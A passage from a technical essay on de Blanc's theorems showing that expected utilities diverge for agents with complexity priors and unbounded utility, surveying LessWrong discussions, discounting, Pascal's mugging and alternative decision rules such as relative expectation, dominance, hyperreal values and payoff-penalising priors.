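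Goetz then suspected a deeper flaw, because uncountably many functions from whole numbers to whole numbers agree with any finite set of data, and uncountably many positive probabilities can't add up to 1. But the agent only has to give positive probability to the computable functions among them, and there are only countably many of those because there are only countably many programs.

Another objection in the thread was that an agent need not care about an infinite future, since the universe will eventually run down. That objection is relevant to de Blanc's 2009 setting, where utility depends on an endless sequence of observations. But as Goetz pointed out, the 2007 theorem is about a single action with a single output. Its infinite sum is over possible worlds, so cutting off the future does not change it.

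### Assigning a probability before knowing whether a program halts

A commenter called Manfred proposed avoiding the divergence by giving world n a probability of 1/2^n divided by its utility. Every term of the expected utility is then 1/2^n, and the sum is 1. Goetz objected that these probabilities needn't add up to 1, but rescaling would fix that. AlephNeil identified the real obstacle, which is that the utility of world n is the utility of program n's output, and program n may never output anything, whereas the floor r(n) "must always return something".

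Calculating Manfred's weight for program n requires running the program to see its output. If it hasn't halted after a billion steps, it may eventually print a gigantic number, which would call for a tiny weight, or it may run forever, in which case it isn't a hypothesis at all. No computable time limit separates these cases. By de Blanc's theorem, no other method can compute a floor for Manfred's weights either, because they make the sum converge. His prior lowers a hypothesis's probability as its payoff grows, so it violates the floor premise by design.

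One comment on *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* concluded that the result is easy to "oversell" because it depends on a "weird constraint". The agent must be able to calculate the probability each program would have as a meaningful hypothesis before knowing whether it is one.

The theorem does depend on this constraint, as the reply says, but the constraint is less weird than it sounds, at least for priors that penalise only complexity. Complexity is a property of a program's text. A computable rule that weights programs by their text gives a number for every program, including those that never halt, and that number is the floor. The rule can't be applied to the halting programs alone, because no program can list exactly the total computable functions, by the diagonal argument given earlier. The objection is stronger against the claim that the theorem covers every prior that gives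 all computable hypotheses a positive probability. Manfred's prior gives them all a positive probability, and its expected utilities can converge.

A steeper penalty does help, however, if the agent considers only hypotheses from a list that a program can produce. De Blanc mentions a smaller hypothesis space as one way to avoid divergence. An example is the set of programs in which each loop's number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. All of these programs halt, and another program can list them. If utility equals output, even the Ackermann penalty makes every expected utility finite for these programs, because they need roughly one more level of nested loops for each extra arrow, and program n has only about log n bits to encode those loops (derived here).

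Goetz suggested a different exclusion. He wrote that an unbounded utility function could escape the theorem if an agent could give zero probability to arbitrary hypotheses whose only merit is that nothing has absolutely ruled them out. His example was a world in which the laws of physics hold at all times except 21 October 2011. The bounded-loop list keeps that world if it can express the laws of physics. It excludes any world that needs an open-ended search and any world whose outputs grow as fast as the Ackermann function. An agent restricted to the list could never come to believe in an excluded world, however strong the evidence.

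A penalty on complexity alone can also keep expected utilities finite without excluding any hypothesis, if it is steeper than every computable penalty. Let M(n) be the largest utility, in absolute value, of any output that programs 1 to n produce on inputs up to n, ignoring runs that never halt. Program n gets weight 2^(−n)/(1 + M(n)). For a given action a, each program n ≥ a then contributes at most 2^(−n) in absolute value. Only finitely many programs come before program a, so every expected utility is finite (derived here). This prior gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability and favours short programs, so it counts as a complexity prior.

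Dividing by M has a drawback, because M grows like the busy beaver function. The Solomonoff prior is also uncomputable, but a computer can approximate it from below. As more programs finish, its estimate of a weight can only rise, so each estimate is a lower bound. With M in the denominator, the estimates can only fall, and however long the computer has run, a program that is still running may halt and push a weight down to almost nothing.

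Very steep penalties also make an agent learn badly. An agent with the Ackermann prior, or with the one based on M, is nearly certain of the first program in the list that fits its data, and moves on only when an observation contradicts that program. Programs a thousand bits long have numbers around 2^1000, so the agent could be confidently wrong up to about 10^301 times before it reached the right one. Under the Solomonoff prior, whenever the agent gives more than half its probability to a wrong prediction, the observation eliminates more than half of the remaining weight. The remaining weight cannot fall below the weight of the true hypothesis, about 2^(−1000) for a thousand-bit program, so this can happen at most about a thousand times (derived here).

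## Does learning from experience remove the problem?

An agent with a Solomonoff prior learns quickly from its mistakes, but its expected utilities still diverge, however much it has seen, unless its observations have put an upper bound on its utility. Experience doesn't rule out enough of the hypotheses with absurd payoffs to prevent this. De Blanc's 2009 theorem establishes the result for an agent that acts and observes forever, while his 2007 theorem covers only a single choice.

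### An agent that acts and perceives in turns

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment responds with a perception. De Blanc represents the environment as a function Q that takes all of the agent's actions so far and returns the next perception, so an action can have consequences much later. The environment and the agent's policy, its rule for acting, together determine everything that happens, so an agent that has settled on a policy is uncertain only about the environment.

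The prior meets the same conditions as in 2007, but utility now depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. After n steps, the agent calculates a policy's expected utility by averaging over the environments that fit its past. The utility for each environment is that of the agent's past perceptions followed by those the policy would lead to in that environment.

### Utility that a program can bound from below

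No program can read an infinite sequence to the end, so a program can evaluate one only from a finite beginning. De Blanc calls U computable if programs can calculate lower and upper bounds on U from any finite beginning, and both bounds approach the true utility as the beginning gets longer.

His theorem requires less than this. U is *computably unbounded from above* if some program L, which takes a finite beginning as its input, has two properties:

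- If L returns a number for a beginning, every infinite sequence with that beginning has at least that much utility.
- For every number m, there is a beginning for which L returns more than m.

L may run forever on some beginnings. The first property doesn't require high utility everywhere, only that L never overstates what a beginning guarantees.

Suppose that every perception is 0 or 1, and that utility is the number of 1s before the first 0. De Blanc requires utilities to be real numbers, so let an endless run of 1s have utility 0. L can return the number of 1s before the first 0 if the beginning contains a 0, and 0 otherwise. For the beginning 1, 1, 1, 0 it returns 3, which is correct whatever comes next. L can return arbitrarily large values because the first 0 can come after any number of 1s, so this utility function is computably unbounded from above.

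It is not computable in de Blanc's sense, though. After any number of 1s without a 0, the utility could still turn out to be arbitrarily large, so no finite upper limit is ever correct. (If there are only finitely many possible perceptions, every utility function that is computable in this sense is bounded, which matters for AIXI.)

The theorem applies this condition only to the set D of infinite sequences that begin with the agent's actual past:

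- **Theorem.** If U is computably unbounded from above on D, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity.
- **Corollary 1.** If U is computably unbounded from below on D, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or minus infinity.
- **Corollary 2.** If U is computably unbounded in both directions on D, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

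The first corollary follows by applying the theorem to −U. The second follows from the theorem and the first corollary, since an expectation can't be both plus and minus infinity.

### What is new in the proof

Like the 2007 proof, this one relies on hypotheses whose payoffs grow as fast as a busy beaver function, but it needs new ways to find good outcomes and to build environments that produce them.

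The search has to find a beginning that guarantees a utility of at least m. It can't try the beginnings one after another, because L might run forever on one of them. For example, suppose that perceptions are whole numbers, and that a sequence starting with i has utility i if program i eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't. L can run program i and return i if the program halts, but otherwise L runs forever.

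De Blanc's solution is to run L on all beginnings in parallel. In effect, the search runs L for one step on the first beginning, then for two steps on the first and one on the second, then for three on the first, two on the second and one on the third, and so on. Some beginning has a guaranteed utility of at least m, and L confirms this in a finite number of steps, so the search eventually finds such a beginning.

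The first version of de Blanc's paper contained an error. Its procedure gave every beginning one step of computation before giving any a second, but there are infinitely many beginnings, so the first round never ended. The revised version uses the Cantor pairing function to put all pairs of a beginning and a time limit into a single list.

For each program that prints a number v, de Blanc builds an environment that searches for a finite sequence of perceptions that begins with the agent's actual past and guarantees a utility of at least v, whatever follows. The environment outputs this sequence one perception per step, then repeats a fixed perception forever. It therefore reproduces the agent's past exactly and still gives a utility of at least v.

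This environment depends only on how many actions the agent has taken, so it yields at least v under every policy, including policies that no program could follow, although the paper's abstract mentions only "computational" ones. The rest of the argument is the same as in 2007 and makes the positive part of the expectation infinite.

The search could return a beginning shorter than the agent's past, and adding a fixed perception to it could contradict what the agent has seen. This can happen at only finitely many payoff levels, because the past has only finitely many beginnings and L gives each of them at most one finite value. Once v exceeds all of these values, the search must return something longer, so the sum still diverges (derived here).

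### Why evidence doesn't help

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an environment E after the agent has seen some data:

P(E | data) = P(data | E) · P(E) / P(data)

If an environment E replays the agent's past, then P(data | E) = 1. P(data) is at most 1, so by Bayes' rule E is at least as probable after the evidence as before. Observation can lower the probability only of environments that did not predict the data with certainty.

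Suppose the prior gives an ordinary hypothesis a probability of one in a million and a jackpot environment one in 10^20. If the agent's observations leave these two but eliminate hypotheses that together held 99.9% of the prior, both become a thousand times more probable, at one in a thousand and one in 10^17. The ordinary hypothesis is still 10^14 times more probable than the jackpot environment, and this ratio won't change while both predict correctly.

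A long past doesn't put the jackpot environment at much of a disadvantage either. Its program can be the ordinary hypothesis's program plus an instruction to do something else from step N onwards, so it doesn't have to store the past as a list. The instruction adds a fixed number of bits plus the bits needed to specify N, which is about 2 log N with the crude code from earlier. If N is a trillion, specifying it takes about 80 bits (derived here).

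If nothing unusual happens at step N, the agent can rule out the environment with a jackpot at step N, but not those with a jackpot at step N + 1 or step 3↑↑↑3. If the true environment is computable, the total probability of all the hypotheses that the agent will eventually refute shrinks towards zero, because their weights have a finite sum and each of them eventually drops out (derived here). The agent's predictions therefore become very reliable, and after a billion uneventful steps it will think a jackpot at the next step extremely unlikely. Its expected utility is still infinite or undefined, because infinitely many jackpot environments remain at every step and the theorem applies to them.

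Experience can also remove the problem by determining the utility. In the example with the 1s and the first 0, every policy has a divergent expected utility after the agent has seen 1, 1, 1. If the next perception is 0, the agent's utility is 3 whatever happens afterwards. U is then constant on D, so every policy has an expected utility of 3.

If a utility function U takes only finite values, then there is at least one finite history after which the theorem stops applying to the agent (derived here). Suppose instead that U were computably unbounded from above after every finite history. Then some history would guarantee a utility above 1, some continuation of it would guarantee a utility above 2, and so on. The infinite sequence that contains all these histories would have a utility greater than every number, which de Blanc's definition doesn't allow.

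This helps little, because nothing makes such a history likely, and the agent might hate it. Allowing infinite utilities doesn't help either. If a computable environment could produce a sequence with infinite utility, that environment would have positive probability and alone would make the expectation diverge.

### Caring about the world and not just perceptions

In the abstract of his 2009 paper, de Blanc warns that the proof may rest on "one not-so-plausible assumption". He later says that the most philosophically questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends, not about the family and friends themselves.

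De Blanc argued against this view of value in a post called *The Domain of Your Utility Function*. The case for the view is that the outside world can affect people's decisions only through their states of mind, so they can only choose between anticipated experiences. He answers by distinguishing the mind that does the calculating from the future minds it imagines. A person comparing plans models each possible future, including other people as well as the person's own later experiences. All the inputs to the calculation are in the person's present mind, but they can describe anything in the modelled future, such as how many people are alive.

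A commenter gave an example with two pills. The first cures your dying friend but leaves you convinced for life that he died. The second lets him die but leaves you convinced that he is well and living far away, and makes you occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Most people would presumably choose the first pill, although the second gives them better experiences.

If utility depends on the world itself, de Blanc's theorem doesn't apply as stated. He says that whether expected utilities are finite would then depend on the utility function, and that it may be possible to extend his argument to some of these functions.

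According to a summary of the 2007 proof in the comments on the LessWrong post *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?*, the argument needs an algorithm that takes any number M and produces a hypothesis that fits the data and in which the agent gets a utility of absolute value greater than M, whatever it does. This condition doesn't mention perceptions, so the argument extends to utility functions that don't depend on them. For example, if utility is the number of happy lives, the program described earlier that simulates m↑↑↑m of them provides such an algorithm, and the expectation diverges (derived here).

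An agent that values happy lives is in one respect worse off than an agent that cares only about its perceptions, because the lives could be in a part of the world it will never observe. If a hypothesis predicts a visible jackpot at step N and the jackpot doesn't come, that observation refutes it, but no perception could refute a hypothesis about lives the agent can't see.

*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* describes an agent of this type. Its author worried that AIXI, whose utility depends only on its input, would tamper with its input channel if it could. In the modified design, utility depends on the program that runs the world and the agent's actions. The post notes that the sum might not converge if utility is unbounded, and assumes a bound afterward.

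Another commenter on de Blanc's post defended the assumption about perceptions. The commenter argued that an agent has access only to its sense data, so it would have to reconstruct the state of the world from its perceptions before applying a utility function to that state. Any utility function over the world that an agent can calculate would then also be a utility function over perceptions.

This defence works if the agent can give each sequence of perceptions the average utility of the worlds that might have produced it. But that average is an expected utility. If utility is unbounded, worlds with identical perceptions can differ enormously in the number of unseen happy lives, and the average may diverge for the same reason as before (derived here). So the defence assumes that the expectations exist, which the theorem puts in doubt.

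### Discounting the future

Many models of choice over time give less weight to later rewards. Goetz, whose attempted counterexample to the 2007 theorem failed, thought that de Blanc's result would no longer apply with this time discounting, and that one could even read the result as an argument for discounting.

The 2009 theorem already allows for discounting, because U can be any function of the whole sequence of perceptions, including a discounted sum of rewards. Whether the theorem applies depends on whether U is still unbounded after discounting.

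The total discounted reward is bounded if the reward at each step is bounded. For example, if every reward is between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the total is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. No hypothesis can predict a larger total, so every expected utility is finite. Without discounting, a hypothesis could predict a reward of 1 at each of the next 3↑↑↑3 steps, for a total of at least 3↑↑↑3.

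One participant in the discussion with Goetz thought it reasonable to limit the utility of what happens in any bounded region of space and time. The participant suggested that weights that fall as 1/t² might then be enough, but probably not weights that fall as 1/t. This is right if the limit applies to each step, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, whereas 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

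Goetz objected to non-exponential discounting because it leads to inconsistent choices. A person might prefer the larger of two distant rewards, then switch to the smaller one as it comes closer. But another commenter pointed out that this happens only if the weights depend on how far a reward is from the present. If they depend on the date instead, they never change, so they can't reverse a preference. De Blanc's utility function assigns a value to the whole sequence from the first step, so any weights in it depend on the date.

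Discounting bounded rewards also solves a separate problem with infinite futures, which can arise even when utility is bounded. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* gives an example with two actions, a and b. If the agent first chooses b at step n, its utility is 1 − 1/n, and if it never chooses b, its utility is 0. Waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best, and an agent that waits forever gets a utility of 0.

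*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excludes such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, meaning roughly that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet this condition. With the 1% discount, two histories that agree for the first thousand steps can differ in utility by at most about 0.004.

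None of this helps if the reward at a single step can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that an agent with a Solomonoff prior has lived for 999 steps. For each whole number k, it considers an environment that replays its past, gives it a reward of 2^k at step 1,000, and gives it nothing after that. As before, the prior weight of this environment is at least 1/(C·k²) for some constant C. The 1% discount reduces the value of a reward at step 1,000 by a factor of about 23,000. So the environment contributes at least

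2^k/(23,000·C·k²)

to the expected utility of every policy. This still grows without limit as k increases. Fifteen more doublings of the reward are enough to make up for the discount, apart from the slight increase in k², so all the discount does is move the crossing point about 15 places further along the list (derived here).

A steeper discount has the same weakness, because a discount depends on when a reward arrives, while the divergence comes from the range of hypotheses about how large it is. However little weight the agent gives to the next step, the reward at that step is large enough under some hypotheses to more than offset the low weight. To prevent this, the agent would have to give zero weight to every future step at which rewards could be arbitrarily large.

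Goetz had in mind rewards that grow no faster than some exponential rate, and a discount steeper than that rate. The sum then converges. For example, if the reward at step t is never more than 2^t and its weight is 1/3^t, the total is at most 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + …, which is 2. But this requires the same limit on growth to hold in every hypothesis, and an agent with a Solomonoff prior also considers environments in which rewards grow as 4^t or as t↑↑t. As with his counterexample, the sum converges only because he leaves out the environments that would make it diverge.

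## Can an agent still rank its actions when expected utilities are undefined?

To choose between actions, an agent only needs to know which is better, not how much each is worth. In 2009 de Blanc concluded that an agent with a Solomonoff-like prior and a computable, unbounded utility function has "no way to choose between policies using expected utility". This goes beyond his theorem, which shows only that each policy's expected utility diverges. Two divergent quantities can still differ by a definite amount. For example, the St. Petersburg game has infinite expected utility, and so does a version that gives one more unit of utility after every sequence of tosses, but the second version is better by exactly one unit however the coin lands.

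### Comparing differences

Mark Colyvan's *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008) makes this idea into a decision rule. Instead of calculating an expected utility for each action and then subtracting, the agent subtracts first, hypothesis by hypothesis, and averages the results:

D(a, b) = sum over all hypotheses h of P(h)·[U(h(a)) − U(h(b))]

The agent prefers a if D is positive and b if D is negative. For the two versions of the St. Petersburg game, every difference is 1, so D is 1.

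The rule also removes the terms that make de Blanc's sums diverge. His 2007 construction turns a program with a huge output into a hypothesis that gives the same huge payoff for every untested input. If a and b are both untested, their payoffs under that hypothesis are equal, so its term is zero.

A small change to the construction brings the problem back. Suppose utility is computable and unbounded above, and y₀ is some ordinary output. The new hypothesis searches for a huge payoff only if the input is a, and returns y₀ for every other untested input. It is computable and fits the data, so the agent must give it a positive probability. De Blanc's busy beaver argument then applies to the difference U(h(a)) − U(y₀), so infinitely many terms of D(a, b) are greater than 1. Exchanging a and b in the program gives infinitely many terms below −1. The positive and negative parts of D are therefore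 both infinite, and D is undefined (derived here). This happens even if utility is bounded below, when the expected utility of each action is plus infinity.

The same argument covers most pairs of policies. Suppose two policies agree up to some finite history consistent with the agent's past, then choose different actions. An environment can reproduce that history, check which action comes next, and deliver a huge payoff for one of them. If utility is still computably unbounded from above after that history, the expected utility difference between the policies is undefined (derived here).

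A different repair replaces the expectation with a long-run average. According to *Making Do Without Expectations*, by the philosopher Paul Bartha, Kenny Easwaran showed in 2008 that the Pasadena game has a "weak expectation", a value that the average winnings over many plays will very probably approach. Bartha proves that some similar games have no weak expectation, and the Solomonoff agent's comparison of a and b has none either. A weak expectation exists only if t times the probability of a result of size t or more shrinks to zero as t increases. By the earlier bound on the Solomonoff weights, that product is unbounded in this comparison (derived here).

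In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson describe Bartha's proposal as comparing two options by the ratio of their advantages over a third. For this agent, both advantages are undefined.

### Stopping the sum early

No practical agent could add up infinitely many terms, so an agent might consider only the more probable hypotheses. In the example below, hypothesis k has probability 2^(−k) and pays 4^k. Odd-numbered hypotheses pay only if the agent chooses a, and even-numbered ones pay only if it chooses b.

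| k | Pays on | Probability | Payoff | Running difference, a minus b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | b | 1/4 | 16 | −2 |
| 3 | a | 1/8 | 64 | 6 |
| 4 | b | 1/16 | 256 | −10 |
| 5 | a | 1/32 | 1,024 | 22 |
| 6 | b | 1/64 | 4,096 | −42 |

The preferred action changes with every hypothesis added. Hypothesis k contributes a term of size 2^k, while all the earlier terms together have size at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 2. The newest term therefore determines which action is preferred, even if all the earlier terms have the opposite sign.

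Hájek and Jackson discuss Nicholas Smith's principle that, for every lottery, there is some probability below which the agent may ignore outcomes. A fixed cutoff gives a finite sum, because at most a hundred hypotheses can each have a probability of 1/100 or more. But the choice then depends on the cutoff. An agent that ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 stops at k = 6 and chooses b. With a cutoff of 1 in 200, it also counts k = 7, the difference becomes 86, and it chooses a. At 1 in 300, the difference is −170, and it chooses b again.

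Another weakness of a cutoff on hypotheses is that it depends on how much detail they contain. Suppose each hypothesis predicts the next thousand tosses of a coin that the agent believes is fair. There are about 10^301 possible sequences, so any ordinary cutoff excludes nearly all of them, probably including the true one. Applying the cutoff to broader outcomes avoids this, but the agent then needs a rule for grouping hypotheses into outcomes.

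The agent could instead choose a only if a stays ahead from some point onwards as hypotheses are added one at a time, but then the choice depends on their order. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, …, the running difference (a minus b) is 2, 10, 6, 38, 22, 150, 86, …, and a is always ahead. In the order 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, …, it is −4, −2, −18, −10, −74, −42, …, and b is always ahead. Both orders include every hypothesis exactly once (derived here). *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, a LessWrong post, finds the same dependence in Pascal's mugging, where the verdict depends on which hypothesis comes last.

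### Cancelling by symmetry

Many people first react to the mugger by thinking that the absurd possibilities must cancel out. Hájek and Jackson point out that an agent who takes the mugger seriously need not wait for a mugger, since any stranger in a crowd might repay the gift of a wallet many times over. Any stranger might also respond to the gift with great harm, and it is hard to see how the calculation turns out once all these possibilities are included. They mention Hiller and Hansen's reply that each mugger has a symmetric counterpart who offers a similar reward for refusing. If the two are equally likely, the agent should keep its money.

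The reply can be stated generally by pairing each hypothesis h with its mirror image h*, which swaps the results of a and b and is otherwise the same. If h and h* have the same probability, their terms in D(a, b) cancel, so the total seems to be zero.

However, arithmetic alone doesn't justify adding the terms in these pairs. Suppose that for each k, one hypothesis pays 4^k on a and another pays 4^k on b, each with probability 2^(−k)/2. Their contributions to D are 1, 2, 4, 8, … and −1, −2, −4, −8, …. Pairing payoffs of equal size gives a total of zero, but pairing each payoff on b with the next larger payoff on a gives 1 + (2 − 1) + (4 − 2) + (8 − 4) + …, which is infinite.

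Exact symmetry is the better justification for indifference between a and b, because it gives them the same probability of producing any given utility. Swapping their labels would change nothing the agent cares about, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. This symmetry requires every hypothesis to have exactly the same probability as its mirror image.

The choice of universal machine can break the symmetry before the agent has seen anything. Suppose that in one programming language, programs that pay on a are two bits shorter than their mirror images, perhaps because the language has an abbreviation for a, and so have four times the weight. If we likewise multiply the weights of the hypotheses in the table that pay on a by four, the running difference becomes 8, 4, 36, 20, 148, 84 (before rescaling the weights to total 1), and a is always ahead. If the hypotheses that pay on b get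 the advantage instead, b is ahead from the second hypothesis onwards.

A designer could remove this bias by giving h and h* the average of their two weights. The result is still a complexity prior, and half of the old prior's computable floor is a floor for the new prior (derived here). So an agent can start with perfect symmetry between a and b, but evidence will probably break that symmetry.

Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* debated how easily evidence breaks the symmetry between an action's chances of causing and preventing enormous harm. One suggested that typing "QWERTYUIOP" could conceivably cause a near-infinity of deaths in a world outside our simulation. Another thought the agent could ignore this possibility because typing the letters seemed exactly as likely to save that world as to destroy it, whereas the mugger's threat provides slight evidence that makes the probabilities unequal.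 A later comment pointed out that even the typing example might not be symmetric, since whoever runs the simulation could have put the idea in someone's head. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a very slight asymmetry is enough to determine the agent's choice.

If a designer requires the prior to stay symmetric between a and b after every possible history, the agent can never learn how a and b differ. After touching a hot stove a thousand times, the agent would still give the same probabilities to the results of touching it and of leaving it alone (derived here). To learn that stoves burn, or that people who make threats sometimes carry them out, the agent needs a prior that lets evidence break the symmetry.

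Once it is lost, pairing hypotheses leaves a remainder at every level of payoff. The remainder depends on small differences in program length, so it may favour paying the mugger at one level and refusing at a higher one. The larger payoffs then dominate, as in the table.

### Dominance

In their reply *Perplexing expectations* (2006), Hájek and Nover report that Colyvan also proposed using dominance reasoning alongside expected utility. They reject his suggestion that the question of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed. Calling the question ill-posed would not help an agent much anyway, because an agent facing two actions still has to do something.

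The simplest form of dominance ranks a above b if a is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under some. It correctly ranks the St. Petersburg game with an extra unit above the original game. But it can never rank two untried actions for an agent with a complexity prior, because some computable hypothesis that fits the data makes a better and another makes b better.

Stochastic dominance can rank more pairs of actions than statewise dominance because it ignores which hypothesis produces which payoff. Action a is better than action b if, for every level of utility, a is at least as likely as b to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. The rule doesn't use expected utilities, so their divergence doesn't affect it.

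In the table's example, a gives the higher chance of getting at least 4 (2/3 versus 1/3) and at least 64 (1/6 versus 1/12), while b gives the higher chance of getting at least 16 (1/3 versus 1/6) and at least 256 (1/12 versus 1/24). The lead changes at each threshold, so neither action dominates the other.

Pascal's mugging is a similar case. Refusing to pay keeps the five dollars, which makes slightly higher levels of ordinary utility more likely. But if the threat counts as evidence and nothing offsets it, paying makes an enormous loss less likely. Stochastic dominance then cannot rank the two options, though nearly everyone thinks refusing is obviously right.

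Stochastic dominance sometimes ranks the actions, but for a poor reason. In the example, when the programming language favours *a* by two bits, the chance of reaching any given positive payoff level is higher with *a* than with *b*. The rule then requires *a*, but only because of an abbreviation in the language (derived here).

### Infinite values

Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead gives divergent sums precise infinite values. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal can be written as an infinite sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω, and 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω. Ord defines the value of an infinite sum as the hyperreal represented by its sequence of running totals. So 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, whereas ordinary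 mathematics gives infinity for both.

Ord values the St. Petersburg gamble by adding up the contributions of utility levels 1, 2, 3, … in order. Level 2 has probability 1/2, level 4 has probability 1/4, and so on, so each power of 2 from 2 upward contributes 1. The other levels contribute nothing. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, which represent the hyperreal ⌊log₂ ω⌋, the base-2 logarithm of ω rounded down. This number is infinite but smaller than any fixed positive fraction of ω. A one-half chance of playing the gamble is worth half as much, as one would hope.

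The value depends on the order of the terms. Ord notes that adding them toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω, which is infinitely larger than ⌊log₂ ω⌋, although the gamble is the same. He also acknowledges that, with his ordering, doubling every payoff doesn't reliably double the gamble's value. If the payoffs are 4, 8, 16, … with the same probabilities, its value is 2⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 2, which is two less than double (derived here).

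The utility order is still reasonable, because it depends only on the chance of each payoff and not on how the programs are numbered. But it doesn't always rank a and b. Applied to the table, it puts a ahead by 2 from level 4 to level 15, b ahead by 2 from level 16 to level 63, and a ahead by 6 from level 64 to level 255. The lead continues to alternate in this way.

When neither of two sequences stays ahead, comparing the hyperreals they represent requires an ultrafilter, a consistent rule that classifies every set of positions in a sequence as large or not large. One hyperreal is greater than another if its sequence is ahead at a large set of positions. Ord's example is 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions form a large set and −ω/2 if the even positions do.

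Choosing one ultrafilter would give every sum a value and rank every pair of actions. But constructing the kind of ultrafilter Ord needs requires the axiom of choice, and no finite text can specify one, so no designer could write it into an agent. Ord prefers to count a comparison as settled only if it holds for every ultrafilter. In the table's example, this leaves the ranking of a and b indeterminate.

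Ord suggests another order that might fix the doubling problem. It arranges the possible results from worst to best and adds up their utility across the probabilities from 0 to 1. In the example, the difference between the running totals for a and b is 4/3, −2/3, 10/3 and −14/3 just before the lead changes each time, and its sign keeps alternating (derived here).

A complexity prior suggests ordering hypotheses from shorter programs to longer ones, but program lengths depend on the universal machine. If hypothesis k in the table has a program k bits longer than some fixed length, a machine that shortens only the programs for hypotheses that favor a, each by two bits, produces the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, …, in which a always leads. Ordering by running time also depends on the machine, since a different machine can make different programs fast. Ord's utility order comes closer to being independent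 of the machine, but the probabilities it uses still come from a particular machine, and it may still give no ranking.

For the same reason, assigning a value to each action wouldn't help the agent much. Suppose that outcome n has utility n and that the agent uses the Solomonoff prior. By the earlier bound on the weights of outcomes, every untested action is worth at least ω/(C·(log₂ ω)²) for some constant C. It is also worth less than any fixed positive fraction of ω, as Ord notes is true of every gamble with only finite payoffs. The absurd hypotheses alone put every action in this range, and an ordinary benefit such as keeping five dollars changes an action's value by only a finite amount (derived here).

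Ord acknowledges that an agent using his approach would value a St. Petersburg ticket at the infinite amount ⌊log₂ ω⌋. The agent would then be indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed outcome worth that much, although the ticket is certain to pay a finite amount. But any finite price would be too low, because a version of the game limited to enough tosses has a higher expected utility. Ord's best guess is that, when infinities are involved, we should give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

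### What an approximating agent would do

A real machine would have to approximate. It could start many programs, run them in parallel, and add a term to the difference between a and b whenever it has finished calculating what a hypothesis pays on both. With a convergent sum this works well, since the terms still missing eventually matter very little. (Bounded utility makes the possible error easy to limit.)

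With a complexity prior and unbounded utility, one term can outweigh all the others found so far. Suppose that after a minute of computation the largest utility the agent has found is 3↑↑↑3, for action a, and that an hour later it finds a program that assigns utility 3↑↑↑↑3 to action b. The second program may be ten bits longer, and so about a thousand times less probable, but a factor of a thousand hardly affects a comparison between numbers this large. The agent therefore switches from a to b, in effect following the most extreme hypothesis it has found so far.

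A faster computer finds larger payoffs sooner, but it doesn't bring the agent closer to a correct answer, because none exists. The agent may switch between actions forever. If it does settle on one, its choice depends partly on the order in which the programs finished (derived here).

One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* predicted that an AI of this kind would be harmless because it would have to work through every equally complex hypothesis before acting, and so would become "a brick". That would be true of an agent that waited for its expected utility sum to converge, but an agent with a deadline would act on whatever it had found by then.

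Such an agent would also be easy to manipulate if its search included the possibilities that people describe to it. Another commenter refused to take tiny probabilities so seriously because anyone could then control the commenter's decisions by making claims with big enough numbers. If the mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people to get five dollars, a passer-by can stop the payment by threatening 3↑↑↑↑↑3 people if the agent pays, and the mugger can then respond with an even larger threat.

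## What if the prior penalises large payoffs?

The agent in the last section can never settle its comparisons, and anyone can steer it by naming a bigger number. One remedy keeps every computable hypothesis and the unbounded utility function, but lowers a hypothesis's probability as its payoff grows. Manfred suggested a prior of this kind in the thread on Goetz's counterexample. A slightly more careful version gives every action a finite expected utility, both before and after the agent sees evidence (derived here).

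### A prior that converges

Suppose the agent has finitely many actions. Number all programs 1, 2, 3, …, and count program i as a hypothesis if it halts on every action. Let Uᵢ(a) be the payoff that hypothesis i predicts for action a, and let mᵢ be the largest of these payoffs in absolute value. The prior gives hypothesis i the probability

P(i) = 2^(−i) / (Z·(1 + mᵢ))

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the weights 2^(−i) add up to at most 1, Z is also at most 1.

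The term that hypothesis i adds to the expected utility of action a has absolute value

P(i)·|Uᵢ(a)| ≤ (2^(−i)/Z) · mᵢ/(1 + mᵢ) < 2^(−i)/Z

The absolute values of the terms therefore add up to less than 1/Z, so the sum converges in every order. The proof does not rely on cancellation between good and bad outcomes, and it also works with the Solomonoff weights 2^(−K) in place of 2^(−i).

Suppose the shortest program for the mugger's world has 1,000 bits. With those weights, its term in the expected utility sum stays below 2^(−1000)/Z, which is less than 10^(−301)/Z, however many victims the mugger names. A threat worth 99 units brings the term to 99% of the 2^(−1000)/Z limit, so going from three arrows to four in the number of victims adds almost nothing.

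Evidence can raise the bound on expected utility but cannot remove it. If the agent observes E, Bayes' rule makes each hypothesis at most 1/P(E) times more probable than before, so the absolute values of the terms add up to less than 1/(Z·P(E)). An observation with a prior probability of one in a million raises the bound by a factor of a million. Over a long life P(E) becomes very small, but it never falls below the prior probability of the true hypothesis, if the agent's prior includes that hypothesis.

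### Why the theorem doesn't apply

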